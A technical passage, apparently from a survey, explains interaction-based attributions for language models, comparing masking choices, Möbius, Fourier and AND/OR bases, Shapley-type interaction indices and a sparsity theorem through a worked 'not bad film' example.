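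That claim depends on whether training has taught the model what the mask token means. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model tuned to rate single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the word leaves only a mask token, which was not in the tuning data, so the model's score for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the training settings. That score is the all-masked output, which the definition of v subtracts from every other score. For models that write text one token at a time, *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) reports that masking produces degenerate outputs, so it uses deletion and resampling instead.

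Hase and colleagues accept that a trained model has only one output for each masked input, and that the output changed because the word was replaced. But they object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and an explanation based on unfamiliar inputs partly reflects the random seed. They propose adding a heavily masked copy of every training example, with the same label, so that masked inputs become familiar to the model. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It does not help explain a model that someone else has already trained, and a retrained model may have different interactions.

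Deletion avoids strange tokens but moves the words that follow. *COFT* (2026), which compares a prompt with a masked version of itself, rejects deletion because removing words changes the syntax and the attention pattern. It instead replaces a phrase of k tokens with k mask tokens, so that every later token keeps its position.

Replacing one character with another can change the number of tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines a test that replaces the letters of a DNA sequence with "N", one at a time. The model DNABERT-2 reads groups of letters as single tokens, but these groups break up as more letters are masked, and at full masking it reads 514 separate characters. HyenaDNA reads one letter at a time, so its token count stays at 513. DNABERT-2's output therefore depends on both the missing letters and the new segmentation.

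The damage from a replacement can be much larger than the effect of the content it replaces. *OmniTrace* (2026), a study of models that read text, images, audio and video, replaced every token of a randomly chosen text passage with the same average vector. This lowered the log-probability by 1.70 nats per token, whichever passage was replaced, compared with 0.03 for replacement with blank tokens. If replacing two passages did less than twice the damage of replacing one, the difference would appear as an interaction between them, regardless of their content. On video and audio, the two kinds of replacement gave similar results.

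Basu and Chakraborty compared deletion with resampling on seven language models and four tasks. In one example, they kept only "gorgeous" and "seductive" from a positive film review. The model retained 79 percent of its original signal when the other words were deleted, but only 39 percent when they were replaced with random words from other reviews ("gorgeous a seductive an"). They also measured how often the words that an explanation ranked highest preserved the prediction better than randomly chosen words did. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence implies another, this happened 86.4 percent of the time with deletion and 42.6 percent with resampling. On long film reviews, the rate for the same model was higher with resampling (91.8 percent) than with deletion (71.3 percent), perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves so little text.

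Basu and Chakraborty found that changing the replacement for masked words changed whether the result met the threshold for a positive verdict in 5 of their 28 comparisons of attention-based explanations. Their experiments evaluated scores for single words, but interaction terms are calculated from the same kind of masked outputs, and a pair's term combines four of them. They recommend reporting results with both replacements and treating agreement as stronger evidence. The same check would suit interactions, though two replacements can share a flaw.

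### Writing the scores as parity patterns

Once the masking is fixed, the same v(S) can still yield different terms. The Fourier transform writes v as a sum of parity patterns. The pattern for a group S is +1 when an even number of its words are present and −1 when an odd number are. For n inputs, the Fourier coefficient is

F(S) = (1/2^n) · sum over all sets T of (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) · v(T),

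and the masked scores come back from

v(T) = sum over all groups S of (−1)^(number of words in both S and T) · F(S).

For "not" and "bad", the sign is plus when both words are present or both are missing, and minus otherwise. The scores with a plus sign are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and those with a minus sign are −1, −3, −1 and −4, so the coefficient is (4 + 9)/8 = 1.625.

| Group S | Möbius m(S) | Fourier F(S) |
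|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | −0.625 |
| not | −1 | −1.125 |
| bad | −3 | 0.125 |
| film | 0 | 0.125 |
| not, bad | 6 | 1.625 |
| not, film | 0 | 0.125 |
| bad, film | −1 | −0.125 |
| not, bad, film | 1 | −0.125 |

F(empty) is the average of all eight scores. The coefficient for "not" is negative because its pattern is −1 when the word is present, so the term contributes +1.125 to the full phrase's score. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022) instead codes a kept input as +1 and a removed one as −1, which reverses the signs of all odd-order coefficients.

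A Möbius coefficient for a pair measures the joint effect with every other word missing, whereas a Fourier coefficient averages over the other words. Without "film", the joint effect of "not" and "bad" is m(not, bad), which is 6. With "film", it is 2 + 1 + 4 + 0 = 7. The average is 6.5, which is four times F(not, bad).

When each word is independently present or absent with equal probability, the Fourier terms are the same as the functional ANOVA terms, as Ferrere and colleagues show. The square of each non-constant coefficient is then the variance of its term. For other probabilities, the parity patterns need the rescaling described earlier.

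### AND, OR and parity

A function can have one term in one basis and a thousand in another. The table gives the number of nonzero terms for three simple rules, each with ten inputs and an output of 0 or 1. The Fourier column includes the constant term.

| The output is 1 when | Möbius terms | Fourier terms | OR terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| all ten inputs are present | 1, of size 1 | 1,024, each of size 1/1,024 | 1,023, each of size 1 |
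| an odd number are present | 1,023, of sizes 1 to 512 | 2, each of size 1/2 | 1,023, of sizes 1 to 512 |
| at least one is present | 1,023, each of size 1 | 1,024, all but the constant of size 1/1,024 | 1, of size 1 |

The first rule is a logical AND, the function a Möbius term represents. To write it in parity patterns, let each input have a factor of (1 − p)/2, where p is −1 if the input is present and +1 if it is missing. The factor is 1 for a present input and 0 for a missing one, so the product of k factors is the AND of k inputs. Expanding the product gives 2^k parity patterns, each with a coefficient of 1/2^k or −1/2^k.

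The parity rule on k inputs has one non-constant Fourier term but 2^k − 1 Möbius terms, one for each non-empty group of inputs. The Möbius coefficients are 1 for each single input, 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 for each pair and 1 − 3 + 6 = 4 for each triple. They keep doubling in size and alternating in sign as the groups get larger. With ten inputs, the coefficient for the full group is −512, although the output never exceeds 1.

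In the example by MacLeod and colleagues, the classifier that detects French behaves roughly like the third rule, since any one remaining French word is enough for detection. Each word alone has a Möbius coefficient of 1, each pair has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and each triple has +1. Ten French words give 1,023 such terms, which sum to 1. An OR term, which counts fully when at least one member of its group is present, describes the same behaviour with a single number.

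Whether a model is sparse, with a few large terms and the rest near zero, therefore depends on the basis. The three-word example has five nonzero Möbius coefficients and eight nonzero Fourier coefficients. But two of the Fourier coefficients, those for "not" and for "not" with "bad", account for 98 percent of the variance.

### Combining AND terms with OR terms

An OR becomes an AND if we swap "present" and "masked", as *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) points out: the effect disappears only when all members of the group are masked. The OR coefficients therefore come from the Möbius formula applied to what remains after each removal:

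O(S) = −sum over all T in S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) · v(all inputs except T).

For a single word, this is the drop in the score when we remove the word from the full phrase, whereas the Möbius coefficient is the word's score on its own. So the two conflicting rules for scoring single words are the first-order terms of two different bases.

The OR basis suits the prompt that Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld tested, in which any one of three demonstration sentences helped the model and any two brought accuracy to 100 percent. The Möbius basis needs seven terms for this prompt, and their absolute values sum to 5.232. In the OR basis there are only three terms, all positive, which sum to the total effect of 1: 0.558 for having any of the three sentences, 0.429 for having the "Bill" or "Gates" sentence, and 0.013 for having the "Bill" sentence or the joining one.

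Networks may use both AND and OR patterns. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* treats "take it easy" as an AND, because its meaning depends on all three words, and "boring and disappointing" as an OR, because either adjective makes a film review negative. The method splits every masked score into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and computes AND terms from v_and and OR terms from v_or. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) proves that the two sets of terms together add up to the masked scores.

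This works for any split, so the method looks for the one whose terms have the smallest sum of absolute values, a standard way to favour few nonzero terms. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to large language models, replacing each masked word with a baseline vector. In one prompt, an OR between "fly" and "airspace" lowers the score of the next word "rules" by 0.53. In another, an AND between "strong" and "spatial" raises the score of "variation" by 0.87.

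The AND terms are unique for a given v_and, and the OR terms for a given v_or, but several splits between v_and and v_or may be equally good. For "not bad film", the absolute values of the terms sum to 12 with AND terms alone and 18 with OR terms alone. The smallest total for any mixture is 10, and many mixtures reach it. One has an OR term of −1 and an AND term of 5 for "not" and "bad" together, 0 for "not" by itself, and −2 for "bad" by itself. Another has an OR term of −3 and an AND term of 3 for the same pair, +2 for "not", and 0 for "bad". Both give −1 to "bad" with "film" and +1 to the triple, and both reproduce every masked score, so the score for "not" depends on which solution the software returns.

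### How errors in the scores affect the terms

Masked scores contain small errors, for example from rounding or low-precision arithmetic. A Möbius coefficient for a non-empty group S adds and subtracts 2^|S| model outputs. If the output errors are independent with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's error has standard deviation 2^(|S|/2) · σ. A Fourier coefficient averages all 2^n outputs with plus or minus signs, so its error has standard deviation σ/2^(n/2). At worst, if every output is off by δ in the least favourable direction, the Möbius error is 2^|S| · δ and the Fourier error is δ.

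With 20 inputs and σ = 0.1, the typical error in a Möbius coefficient is 0.2 for a pair of inputs, 0.57 for a group of five, 3.2 for a group of ten and 102 for all twenty. Every non-constant Fourier coefficient has an error of about 0.0001.

The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of the Fourier basis, because Fourier coefficients can also be tiny. An AND of ten inputs with an effect of 1 has Fourier coefficients of about 0.001. If the model has 20 inputs, these are well above the error of 0.0001. If it has only those ten inputs, the Fourier error is 0.003, and the ratio of the coefficient to its error is the same in both bases. The Fourier advantage comes from averaging over masks of the other inputs, which requires more model runs.

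The bases also differ in which outputs matter most. An error of 0.4 in the score for the full phrase "not bad film" changes only the triple's Möbius coefficient, by 0.4, but changes all eight Fourier coefficients by 0.05. The same error in the output for the all-masked input, the least natural of all, changes every Möbius coefficient by 0.4, because the empty set is a subset of every group.

Kang and colleagues give noise as the reason for building SPEX on the Fourier transform. Their earlier algorithm searched for large Möbius coefficients directly and had theoretical guarantees under an assumed form of noise, but they report that it failed in practice. Readers who want AND terms can still convert the result:

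m(S) = (−2)^|S| · sum of F(T) over all groups T that contain S.

For "not" and "bad" this is 4 × (1.625 − 0.125) = 6. The factor of 2^|S| magnifies any errors in the Fourier coefficients, so the conversion works best when the fitted sum has few terms and accurate coefficients.

Studies of AND and OR terms deal with noise by adjusting the scores. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) and *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) both warn that small errors can strongly affect high-order terms, so both estimate and remove a noise term. *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* suggests limiting the adjustment to each masked score to 5 percent of the total effect. Because a five-word Möbius coefficient combines 32 scores, adjustments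 within this limit could still change it by up to 1.6 times the total effect. The original scores may therefore contain large high-order terms that are absent after the adjustment.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested how well several methods identify the type of evidence planted in a text, which was either in one word, repeated in two words, or present only when two words occurred together. On rounded scores, an index that averages a pair's joint effect over many masked versions of the text reached an F1 of 0.901, where 1 is perfect, while a Bayesian decomposition reached 0.300. Möbius terms reached only 0.632 even with exact scores, so rounding was not their only problem. Some of the errors may come from the planted labels, because the model's exact scores matched the intended pattern in every redundant case but in only 35 to 38 percent of the single-word cases and 3 to 6 percent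 of the joint ones. The result therefore supports averaging for detecting redundancy, but not for detecting the other two types.

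## What is lost when the sum stops at order k

Truncation keeps only the terms up to a chosen order k. There are three ways to truncate, and they usually give the remaining terms different values. One can drop the terms above order k and leave the others unchanged, refit the remaining terms to predict the masked scores as well as possible, or divide the effects of the larger groups among the smaller ones.

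### Dropping the larger terms

For "not bad film", the Möbius coefficients of the single words add up to −4. Adding the pairs' coefficients brings the sum to 1, and adding the triple's brings it to 2, the model's actual score. Stopping at order 1 therefore gives a strongly negative score to a phrase of praise.

Stopping the sum at order k still gives the correct v(S) for every set S of up to k inputs, because v(S) depends only on the terms for groups inside S. All the error is in larger sets, including the largest, which is the full input we wanted to explain.

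Raising k does not always reduce the error. Suppose a model has ten inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are present and 0 otherwise. With all ten present, the output is 0. Stopping the Möbius sum at order 1 gives 10, and stopping at orders 2 through 6 gives −80, 400, −1,280, 2,752 and −3,968. Each added order overshoots 0 until the tenth, which brings the sum to exactly 0.

### Refitting the terms that remain

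The second approach chooses new values for the terms up to order k by least squares. Its success is usually measured by faithfulness, or R². If g(S) is the sum of the kept terms for all groups inside S, including a constant for the empty group, then

R² = 1 − (average of (v(S) − g(S))²) / (variance of v(S)).

An R² of 1 means that g predicts the score perfectly, 0 means that it does no better than always predicting the average score, and a negative value means that it does worse. The average and the variance both require a distribution over masks. The simplest is the uniform distribution, where each input is present with probability one half, independently of the others.

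For the running example, the best fit at order 1 has a constant of −1.5, a score of 2.25 for "not", and −0.25 each for "bad" and "film". Its R² is 0.33, and it predicts 0.25 for the full phrase. At order 2, R² rises to 0.996 and every prediction is off by exactly 0.125. Dropping the higher-order Möbius terms without refitting gives an R² of −1.29 at order 1 and 0.969 at order 2.

With uniform masks, the average squared error of the best fit up to order k equals the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients above order k. The proof starts from the orthogonality of functional ANOVA terms. Fourier terms are ANOVA terms under uniform masks, so the product of two different parity patterns averages to 0, and the product of a pattern with itself is always 1.

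Any sum of AND terms up to order k is also a sum of parity patterns up to order k, because the AND of a group expands into patterns on its subsets. Let c(S) be the coefficients of g in this form. When we square v − g and average it, all products of different patterns vanish, which leaves

average squared error = sum over |S| ≤ k of (F(S) − c(S))² + sum over |S| > k of F(S)².

The choice of g affects only the part with |S| ≤ k. Setting c(S) = F(S) reduces that part to 0 and leaves the sum of the squared coefficients above order k. Dividing this sum by the variance, which is the sum of all squared coefficients except the constant's, gives 1 − R². In the example, the coefficients above order 1 contribute 1.625² + 3 × 0.125² = 2.69 out of a variance of 3.98, so R² is 0.33.

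The best Fourier coefficients stay the same as k increases, but the AND coefficients of the same fit change. The score for "not" is 2.25 at order 1 and −1.25 at order 2, because at order 2 the pair "not bad" has its own term. A word's scores from fits of different orders are therefore not comparable.

Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, describe the best fit as an orthogonal projection. They credit Hammer and Holzman with the formulas for orders 1 and 2, and Grabisch and colleagues with the formula for any order. In the order-k fit, the coefficient of a group of exactly k inputs is its joint effect averaged over all masks of the other inputs. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf interaction index. For "not" and "bad" it is the 6.5 calculated earlier.

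### Masks close to the full input

Masks drawn uniformly at random remove half the words on average, but a reader may care more about small changes to the text. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* uses the uniform distribution for its theory but explicitly allows a different one for evaluating explanations.

Marichal and Mathonet solve the fitting problem for masks that keep each input independently with its own probability. Suppose every input has the same probability p, and let x be 1 for a kept input and 0 for a missing one. The factor (x − p)/√(p(1 − p)) then replaces each input's plus or minus sign in a parity pattern. Products of these factors are also orthogonal, so the error is still a sum of their squared coefficients above order k. The table shows how the best order-1 scores and the R² values in the running example depend on p.

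| Probability of keeping a word | not | bad | film | R² at order 1 | R² at order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.39 | −2.49 | −0.09 | 0.65 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.33 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 5.21 | 2.31 | −0.09 | 0.88 | 0.9998 |

At p = 0.9, 73 percent of the masks leave the phrase intact, 24 percent remove one word, and only 3 percent remove two or more, so single-word scores miss few joint effects. As p approaches 1, the word scores approach 6, 3 and 0, the drops from removing one word at a time. As p approaches 0, they approach −1, −3 and 0, the scores of the words alone. The two simple rules that gave "bad" opposite signs are therefore limits of the same least-squares method with different masks.

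A good fit to lightly masked inputs may fail on others. The order-1 fit for p = 0.9 has an R² of 0.88 on its own masks but −0.98 on uniform ones. When every word is masked, it predicts a score of −5.5, but the actual score is 0.

The distribution of masks can also reverse the sign of an interaction. Marichal and Mathonet consider a majority vote of three, where the output is 1 when at least two members are present. The interaction between two members is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third is present. At p = 0.9 it is −0.8, because the third member is usually present and only one more is needed. At p = 0.1 it is +0.8, because both are usually needed. With uniform masks, p is 0.5 and the interaction is 0. Sarpong and Commey list five choices that attribution studies should report, including the distribution of perturbed inputs.

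### Reassigning the larger effects: the Shapley value

The third approach divides the effects of larger groups among smaller ones so that the scores add up to the model's output. At order 1, the standard rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a coalition's earnings among its members.

To compute each word's Shapley value, we add the words to an empty input one at a time, record how much the score changes when each word is added, and average those changes over all possible orders. Three words have six possible orders. In the two orders where "not" comes first, it changes the score by −1. When it comes second, it changes the score by 5 if "bad" came first and by −1 if "film" did. In the two orders where it comes last, it changes the score by 6. The average is 14/6, or about 2.33. By the same method, "bad" and "film" each get about −0.17, and the three values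 add up to 2.

The Möbius coefficients give the same result more directly. Each group's coefficient is divided equally among its members, so the value of input i is the sum of m(S)/|S| over all groups S that contain i. For "not", this sum is −1 + 6/2 + 0/2 + 1/3. A third method, due to Guillermo Owen, averages the order-1 scores in the last table over every p from 0 to 1.

The Shapley value is the only way of assigning scores to inputs that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the full output, and symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that have the same effect in every context. Linearity requires each input's score for the sum of two models to equal the sum of its scores for each model. The dummy axiom requires a score of 0 for an input that never changes the output.

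Shapley values split each interaction equally among its inputs, so they don't show which interactions an effect came from. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) point out in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that different functions can have the same Shapley values. For example, a model that adds 2.33 for "not" and −0.17 for each of the other words has the same Shapley values as the running example, although it contains no negation. An input can also have a Shapley value of 0 while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign that cancel out.

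### Four ways to score groups

An interaction index scores each group up to order k. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) emphasises that the four axioms no longer determine a single index when k is above 1. Each index below therefore adds a requirement or drops the efficiency axiom.

The indices use the joint effect of a group S when the inputs in another set T are already present:

Δ_S(T) = sum over all L in S of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(T and L together).

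For a pair S, Δ_S is the score with both inputs present, minus the two scores with only one present, plus the score with neither. The inputs in T are present in all four scores. When T is empty, Δ_S is the Möbius coefficient m(S).

The Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens averages the joint effect over sets T outside S:

I(S) = sum over T of |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S(T).

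For single inputs, the Shapley interaction index equals the Shapley value. It replaces the efficiency axiom with a recursive one, under which the score of a pair is the Shapley value of one input when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. A group T with Möbius coefficient m(T) adds m(T)/(|T| − |S| + 1) to the score of each of its subsets S.

These scores don't add up to the output. In the running example, the single values are 2.33, −0.17 and −0.17, and the pair scores are 6.5, 0.5 and −0.5, for a total of 8.5 instead of 2. The single values already add up to 2, so the pairs count the same effects again. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that this inflates interactions. For the product of n inputs, the pair scores add up to n/2, although the output is 1. For a majority vote of three, every pair gets 0 because joint effects of opposite sign cancel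 in the average, and the triple gets −2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley-Taylor index instead. Below order k, it uses the Möbius coefficients unchanged. At order k it is

ST(S) = (k/n) · sum over T outside S of Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Its additional requirement, the interaction distribution axiom, prevents a larger group from contributing to any group smaller than k. The whole effect of a group of t > k inputs therefore goes to its subsets of size k, in equal shares of m(T)/C(t, k). In the running example at order 2, the triple's coefficient of 1 adds a third to each pair, which makes the pair scores 6.33, 0.33 and −0.67. The single scores stay at −1, −3 and 0.

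The "Taylor" in Shapley-Taylor refers to the Taylor series, which approximates a function by its derivatives at one point. Let g(t) be the average output when each input is present with probability t. Expanding g around t = 0 gives the scores below order k, and the remainder gives the scores at order k.

With Shapley-Taylor, a reader knows exactly what the lower-order scores mean. Dhamdhere and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds 1 for each of three inputs and c for all three together. Shapley-Taylor gives each input 1 and each pair c/3. For the majority vote of three, it gives each input 0, since no member can win alone, and each pair 1/3. However, the lower-order scores reflect only nearly empty inputs, which may be the least natural ones.

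Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values, where n stands for the order k, keep the Shapley interaction index at the highest order and correct the lower scores until the total is right. At order 2, the score of a single input is its Shapley value minus half the scores of all pairs that contain it. In general, the step from order k − 1 to order k is

Φ_k(S) = Φ_(k−1)(S) + B_(k−|S|) · sum of I(U) over all groups U of size k that contain S.

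The B's are the Bernoulli numbers (B₁ = −1/2, B₂ = 1/6, B₃ = 0, and so on). For groups of size k, Φ_k is the Shapley interaction index. At order 2, each pair within a group of t > 2 inputs receives 1/(t − 1) of the group's effect, and each single input receives 1/t − 1/2, which is negative and offsets the double counting in the pairs.

These values connect two familiar explanations, because they are the Shapley values at order 1 and the Möbius coefficients when k reaches the number of inputs. According to Muschalik and colleagues, the order-2 values also solve a least-squares problem with particular weights on the masks. But the negative shares can produce strange main effects. In the model that adds c for three inputs together, each input gets 1 − c/6, which is negative when c exceeds 6, even though every input raises the output in every context. (Dhamdhere and colleagues, who discuss the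 same correction, print this value as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives c/6.)

Faith-Shap, proposed by Tsai and colleagues, starts from the least-squares fit. It chooses the terms up to order k that minimise

sum over S of μ(S) · (v(S) − g(S))², with μ(S) proportional to (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)),

while requiring g to be exact for the empty and full inputs. The weights favour masks that keep very few or very many inputs. With ten inputs, a mask that keeps one counts 70 times as much as a mask that keeps five. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this least-squares kind that satisfies all four axioms. They also give its solution in Möbius terms:

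FS(S) = m(S) + (−1)^(k−|S|) · |S|/(k + |S|) · C(k, |S|) · sum over T of C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) · m(T),

where T runs over all groups larger than k that contain S. At order 2, a triple passes 1/2 of its coefficient to each pair and −1/6 to each single input. For three inputs this is the same as n-Shapley.

The table compares the order-2 scores for "not bad film". The last row is the least-squares fit with uniform masks, which Tsai and colleagues call Faith-Banzhaf. Its total includes a constant of 0.125.

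| Method | not | bad | film | not, bad | not, film | bad, film | Total | R², uniform masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the triple | −1 | −3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0.969 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −3 | 0 | 6.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 2 | 0.990 |
| n-Shapley, Faith-Shap | −1.17 | −3.17 | −0.17 | 6.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.995 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1.25 | −3.25 | −0.25 | 6.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.875 | 0.996 |

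The differences are small because the triple's coefficient is small, but they matter much more when a high-order effect is large. If the output is 1 when all ten inputs are present and 0 otherwise, the order-2 scores are as follows.

| Method | Each single input | Each pair | Predicted output, all ten present (true value 1) | Predicted output, five present (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.022 | 1 | 0.22 |
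| n-Shapley | −0.4 | 0.111 | 1 | −0.89 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.145 | 0.055 | 1 | −0.18 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (constant 0.035) | −0.016 | 0.004 | 0.055 | −0.004 |

Faith-Banzhaf predicts almost every masked output well but misses nearly all of the output for the full input. The other three methods are exact for the full input but less accurate for masked inputs. No set of single and pairwise terms can represent this function exactly.

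Faith-Shap also takes relatively few model runs to estimate. Tsai and colleagues tested it on a BERT model that rated 15-word film reviews. Estimating the pair scores to a fixed accuracy took an average of 887 model runs for Faith-Shap, 2,781 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. The comparison favours Faith-Shap somewhat, because they estimated it with a regression that assumes most terms are near zero and the other two by sampling random orderings. In a review containing "Never forgot this movie", the strongest interaction was between "Never" and "forgot", at +0.818.

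Lundstrom and Razaviyayn argue that the right index depends on the purpose of the explanation. They also question the equal division that all of these methods use. For the function x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ with both inputs equal to 2 and a baseline of 0, the Shapley value gives each input half the output. Integrated Gradients, which follows the function's slope from the baseline to the input, assigns 100/101 of the output to x₁. They find this split more plausible given the exponents, but it can't be computed from the masked scores alone because those contain no information about the exponents.

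Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if the Möbius coefficients above order k are all zero, n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree and recover the model's terms exactly. They state the result for masked scores that average over values of the missing inputs, drawn either without regard to the other inputs or, if the inputs are independent, conditional on them. An additive model can lose nothing at order 1 even if its response to each input is sharply curved.

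### Parity and redundancy

With uniform masks, R² is 0 at every order below n for the parity of n inputs, because its only nonzero Fourier coefficient apart from the constant belongs to the full group. For example, the best fit of order 9 to a ten-input parity is the constant 1/2. Even when nine of the inputs are known, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the tenth is equally likely to be present or absent.

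Parity looks simpler when the masks keep most of the inputs. If each input is present with probability 0.9, order-1 terms reach an R² of 0.60 for three inputs, because most masks remove at most one input, and removing one always flips the output. For ten inputs, R² is only 0.07, because masks often remove two or more.

Bordt and von Luxburg tested a similar function on continuous inputs, a checkerboard in k dimensions whose output switches between 0 and 1 from one square to the next. When they used too few samples to estimate the averages that define the masked scores, their results showed lower-order effects that the function doesn't have. For k = 3, these false effects disappeared with more samples. For k = 7, they could detect the interaction but could not estimate it precisely even with a million samples. The low-order terms in an explanation can therefore be wrong even when the software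 allows terms of every order.

Redundancy causes a different problem, as in the classifier that detects French. If any one of ten inputs is enough for an output of 1, removing each input on its own changes nothing, so each gets a score of 0. The same happens with any method that only considers masks very close to the full input. Shapley values give each input 0.1, but they predict 0.5 when five inputs remain, although the output is still 1. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each input 1 and each pair −0.2, which predicts 3 for the same five inputs, while Faith-Shap predicts 1.18.

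R² is hard to interpret for this function. With uniform masks, the output equals 1 for 1,023 of every 1,024 masks, and the best order-1 fit has an R² of only 0.01. Yet its typical error is about 0.03, because the output barely varies. A low R² can mean that a model has complicated interactions or that its output hardly changes under the chosen masks, and the average squared error helps distinguish the two.

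### Why scores can add up and still predict badly

Efficiency is a single equation that requires the scores to add up to the output for the full input. It places no condition on the 2^n − 2 masks between the full and empty inputs. Raising any score by 10 and lowering another by 10 keeps the total correct.

The Shapley values for "not bad film" add up to exactly 2, the model's output, but their R² on uniform masks is −0.34. They predict 2.33 for "not" alone, where the output is −1, and −0.33 for "bad film", where the output is −4. About half of this error comes from requiring the prediction for the empty input to be 0. If we add the best constant, −1.625, to every prediction, R² rises to 0.32, almost the maximum at order 1. But with the constant included, the values no longer add up to the output.

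Tsai and colleagues give an example with eleven workers on a task that needs at least two people. With two or more present, each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.2 through friction, so the total for all eleven is 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor at order 2 gives every person 0 because one person alone achieves nothing. By efficiency and symmetry, every pair must then get 0 as well. These scores sum to the correct total for all eleven, but they also predict 0 for a team of five or six, which actually produces 3. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, close to the rule that generated the data. However, it predicts 0.95 for a lone worker, while Shapley-Taylor correctly predicts 0.

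Ten-input parity gives a more extreme case. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor assigns 1 to each input and −2/9 to each pair. These scores add up to 0, the correct output when all ten inputs are present. With four inputs present, they predict 2.67, although the output is 0. Over masks drawn uniformly at random, their R² is about −17, so predicting 1/2 every time would be far more accurate.

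## How much of a trained network lies in low-order terms

Stopping at pairs loses less than 1 percent of the variance for "not bad film" and all of it for a ten-input parity. Researchers have studied where trained networks lie between these extremes, using one theorem and a series of measurements. Most of this work concerns sparsity, which means having few nonzero terms and is not the same as low order. An AND of ten inputs has a single Möbius term, but its order is 10. A model that adds 1 for every pair among ten inputs has 45 terms, all of order 2.

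### A theorem on when large terms are few

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network has few large Möbius coefficients if its masked scores meet three conditions. Let ū(m) be the average of v(S) over all sets S that keep exactly m of the n inputs.

- **No very high orders.** Every coefficient above some order M is 0, where M is smaller than n.
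- **Monotonicity.** ū(m) never falls as m grows, so the model's confidence rises on average as more of the input remains.
- **No collapse.** For any m′ below m, ū(m′) is at least (m′/m)^p · ū(m), where p is a positive constant. With p = 1, half the inputs must preserve at least half of the average score, and with p = 2 at least a quarter.

The proof first adds up the coefficients of each order. Let A(k) be the sum of all coefficients of order k. A set of m inputs contains a fraction C(m, k)/C(n, k) of all groups of size k, so

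ū(m) = sum over k from 1 to M of C(m, k)/C(n, k) · A(k).

In the running example, A(1) is −4 and A(2) is 5, which gives ū(2) = (2/3)(−4) + (1/3)(5) = −1. This equals the average of the three pairs' scores, 2, −1 and −4.

Monotonicity gives ū(m) ≥ 0 for every m, and the no-collapse condition gives ū(m) ≤ m^p · ū(1). Applying these bounds at several values of m together limits the size of A(k) to about n^(p+δ) · ū(1), plus lower powers of n, where δ is a correction to the exponent.

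The next step goes from a sum to a count. Let η(k) be the size of A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute values of the order-k coefficients, so that η(k) is near 0 when positive and negative effects cancel. Each coefficient of size τ or more adds at least τ to the sum of absolute values. The number of such coefficients is therefore at most |A(k)|/(τ · η(k)), or roughly

ū(1) · n^(p+δ) / (τ · η(k)).

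The number of possible groups of size k grows like n^k, so for large inputs and small p the bound allows only a small fraction of them.

The bound weakens if the sums for different orders nearly cancel, because its correction δ, which depends on the network's own coefficients, can then become large. Strong cancellation within one order also weakens it, although Ren and colleagues argue that the count stays far below the number of possible groups unless η(k) is exponentially small. The theorem assumes that networks avoid high orders, so it can't be used to show that they do. Ren and colleagues defend this assumption with the example of an AND among 100 inputs, which would vanish if any one of them were masked. They regard such a pattern as overfitting that networks don't commonly learn.

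Their paper lists functions that violate the conditions:

| Condition | Function that violates it | Effect on the Möbius terms |
|---|---|---|
| No very high orders | Recognising the sky from any one of many blue patches | One term for every group of those patches |
| Monotonicity | A score of +1 if an odd number of inputs remain and −1 if an even number do | One term for every group of inputs |
| No collapse | Deciding whether a sequence of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s | Possibly many terms, since the answer depends on every digit |

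The last function also breaks monotonicity. A model that adds 1 for every pair of inputs breaks only the no-collapse condition, because it outputs 0 for one input alone and 1 for two. Because ū(1) = 0, the bound would allow no terms, but the model has one for every pair.

Ren and colleagues reply that the sky detector's OR is a single concept, and that removing it is likely to leave a sparse output. They consider the odd-even score atypical of classification. But ordinary negation can violate monotonicity too. For "not bad film", the average score falls from 0 with no words to −1.33 with one, then rises to −1 with two and 2 with all three.

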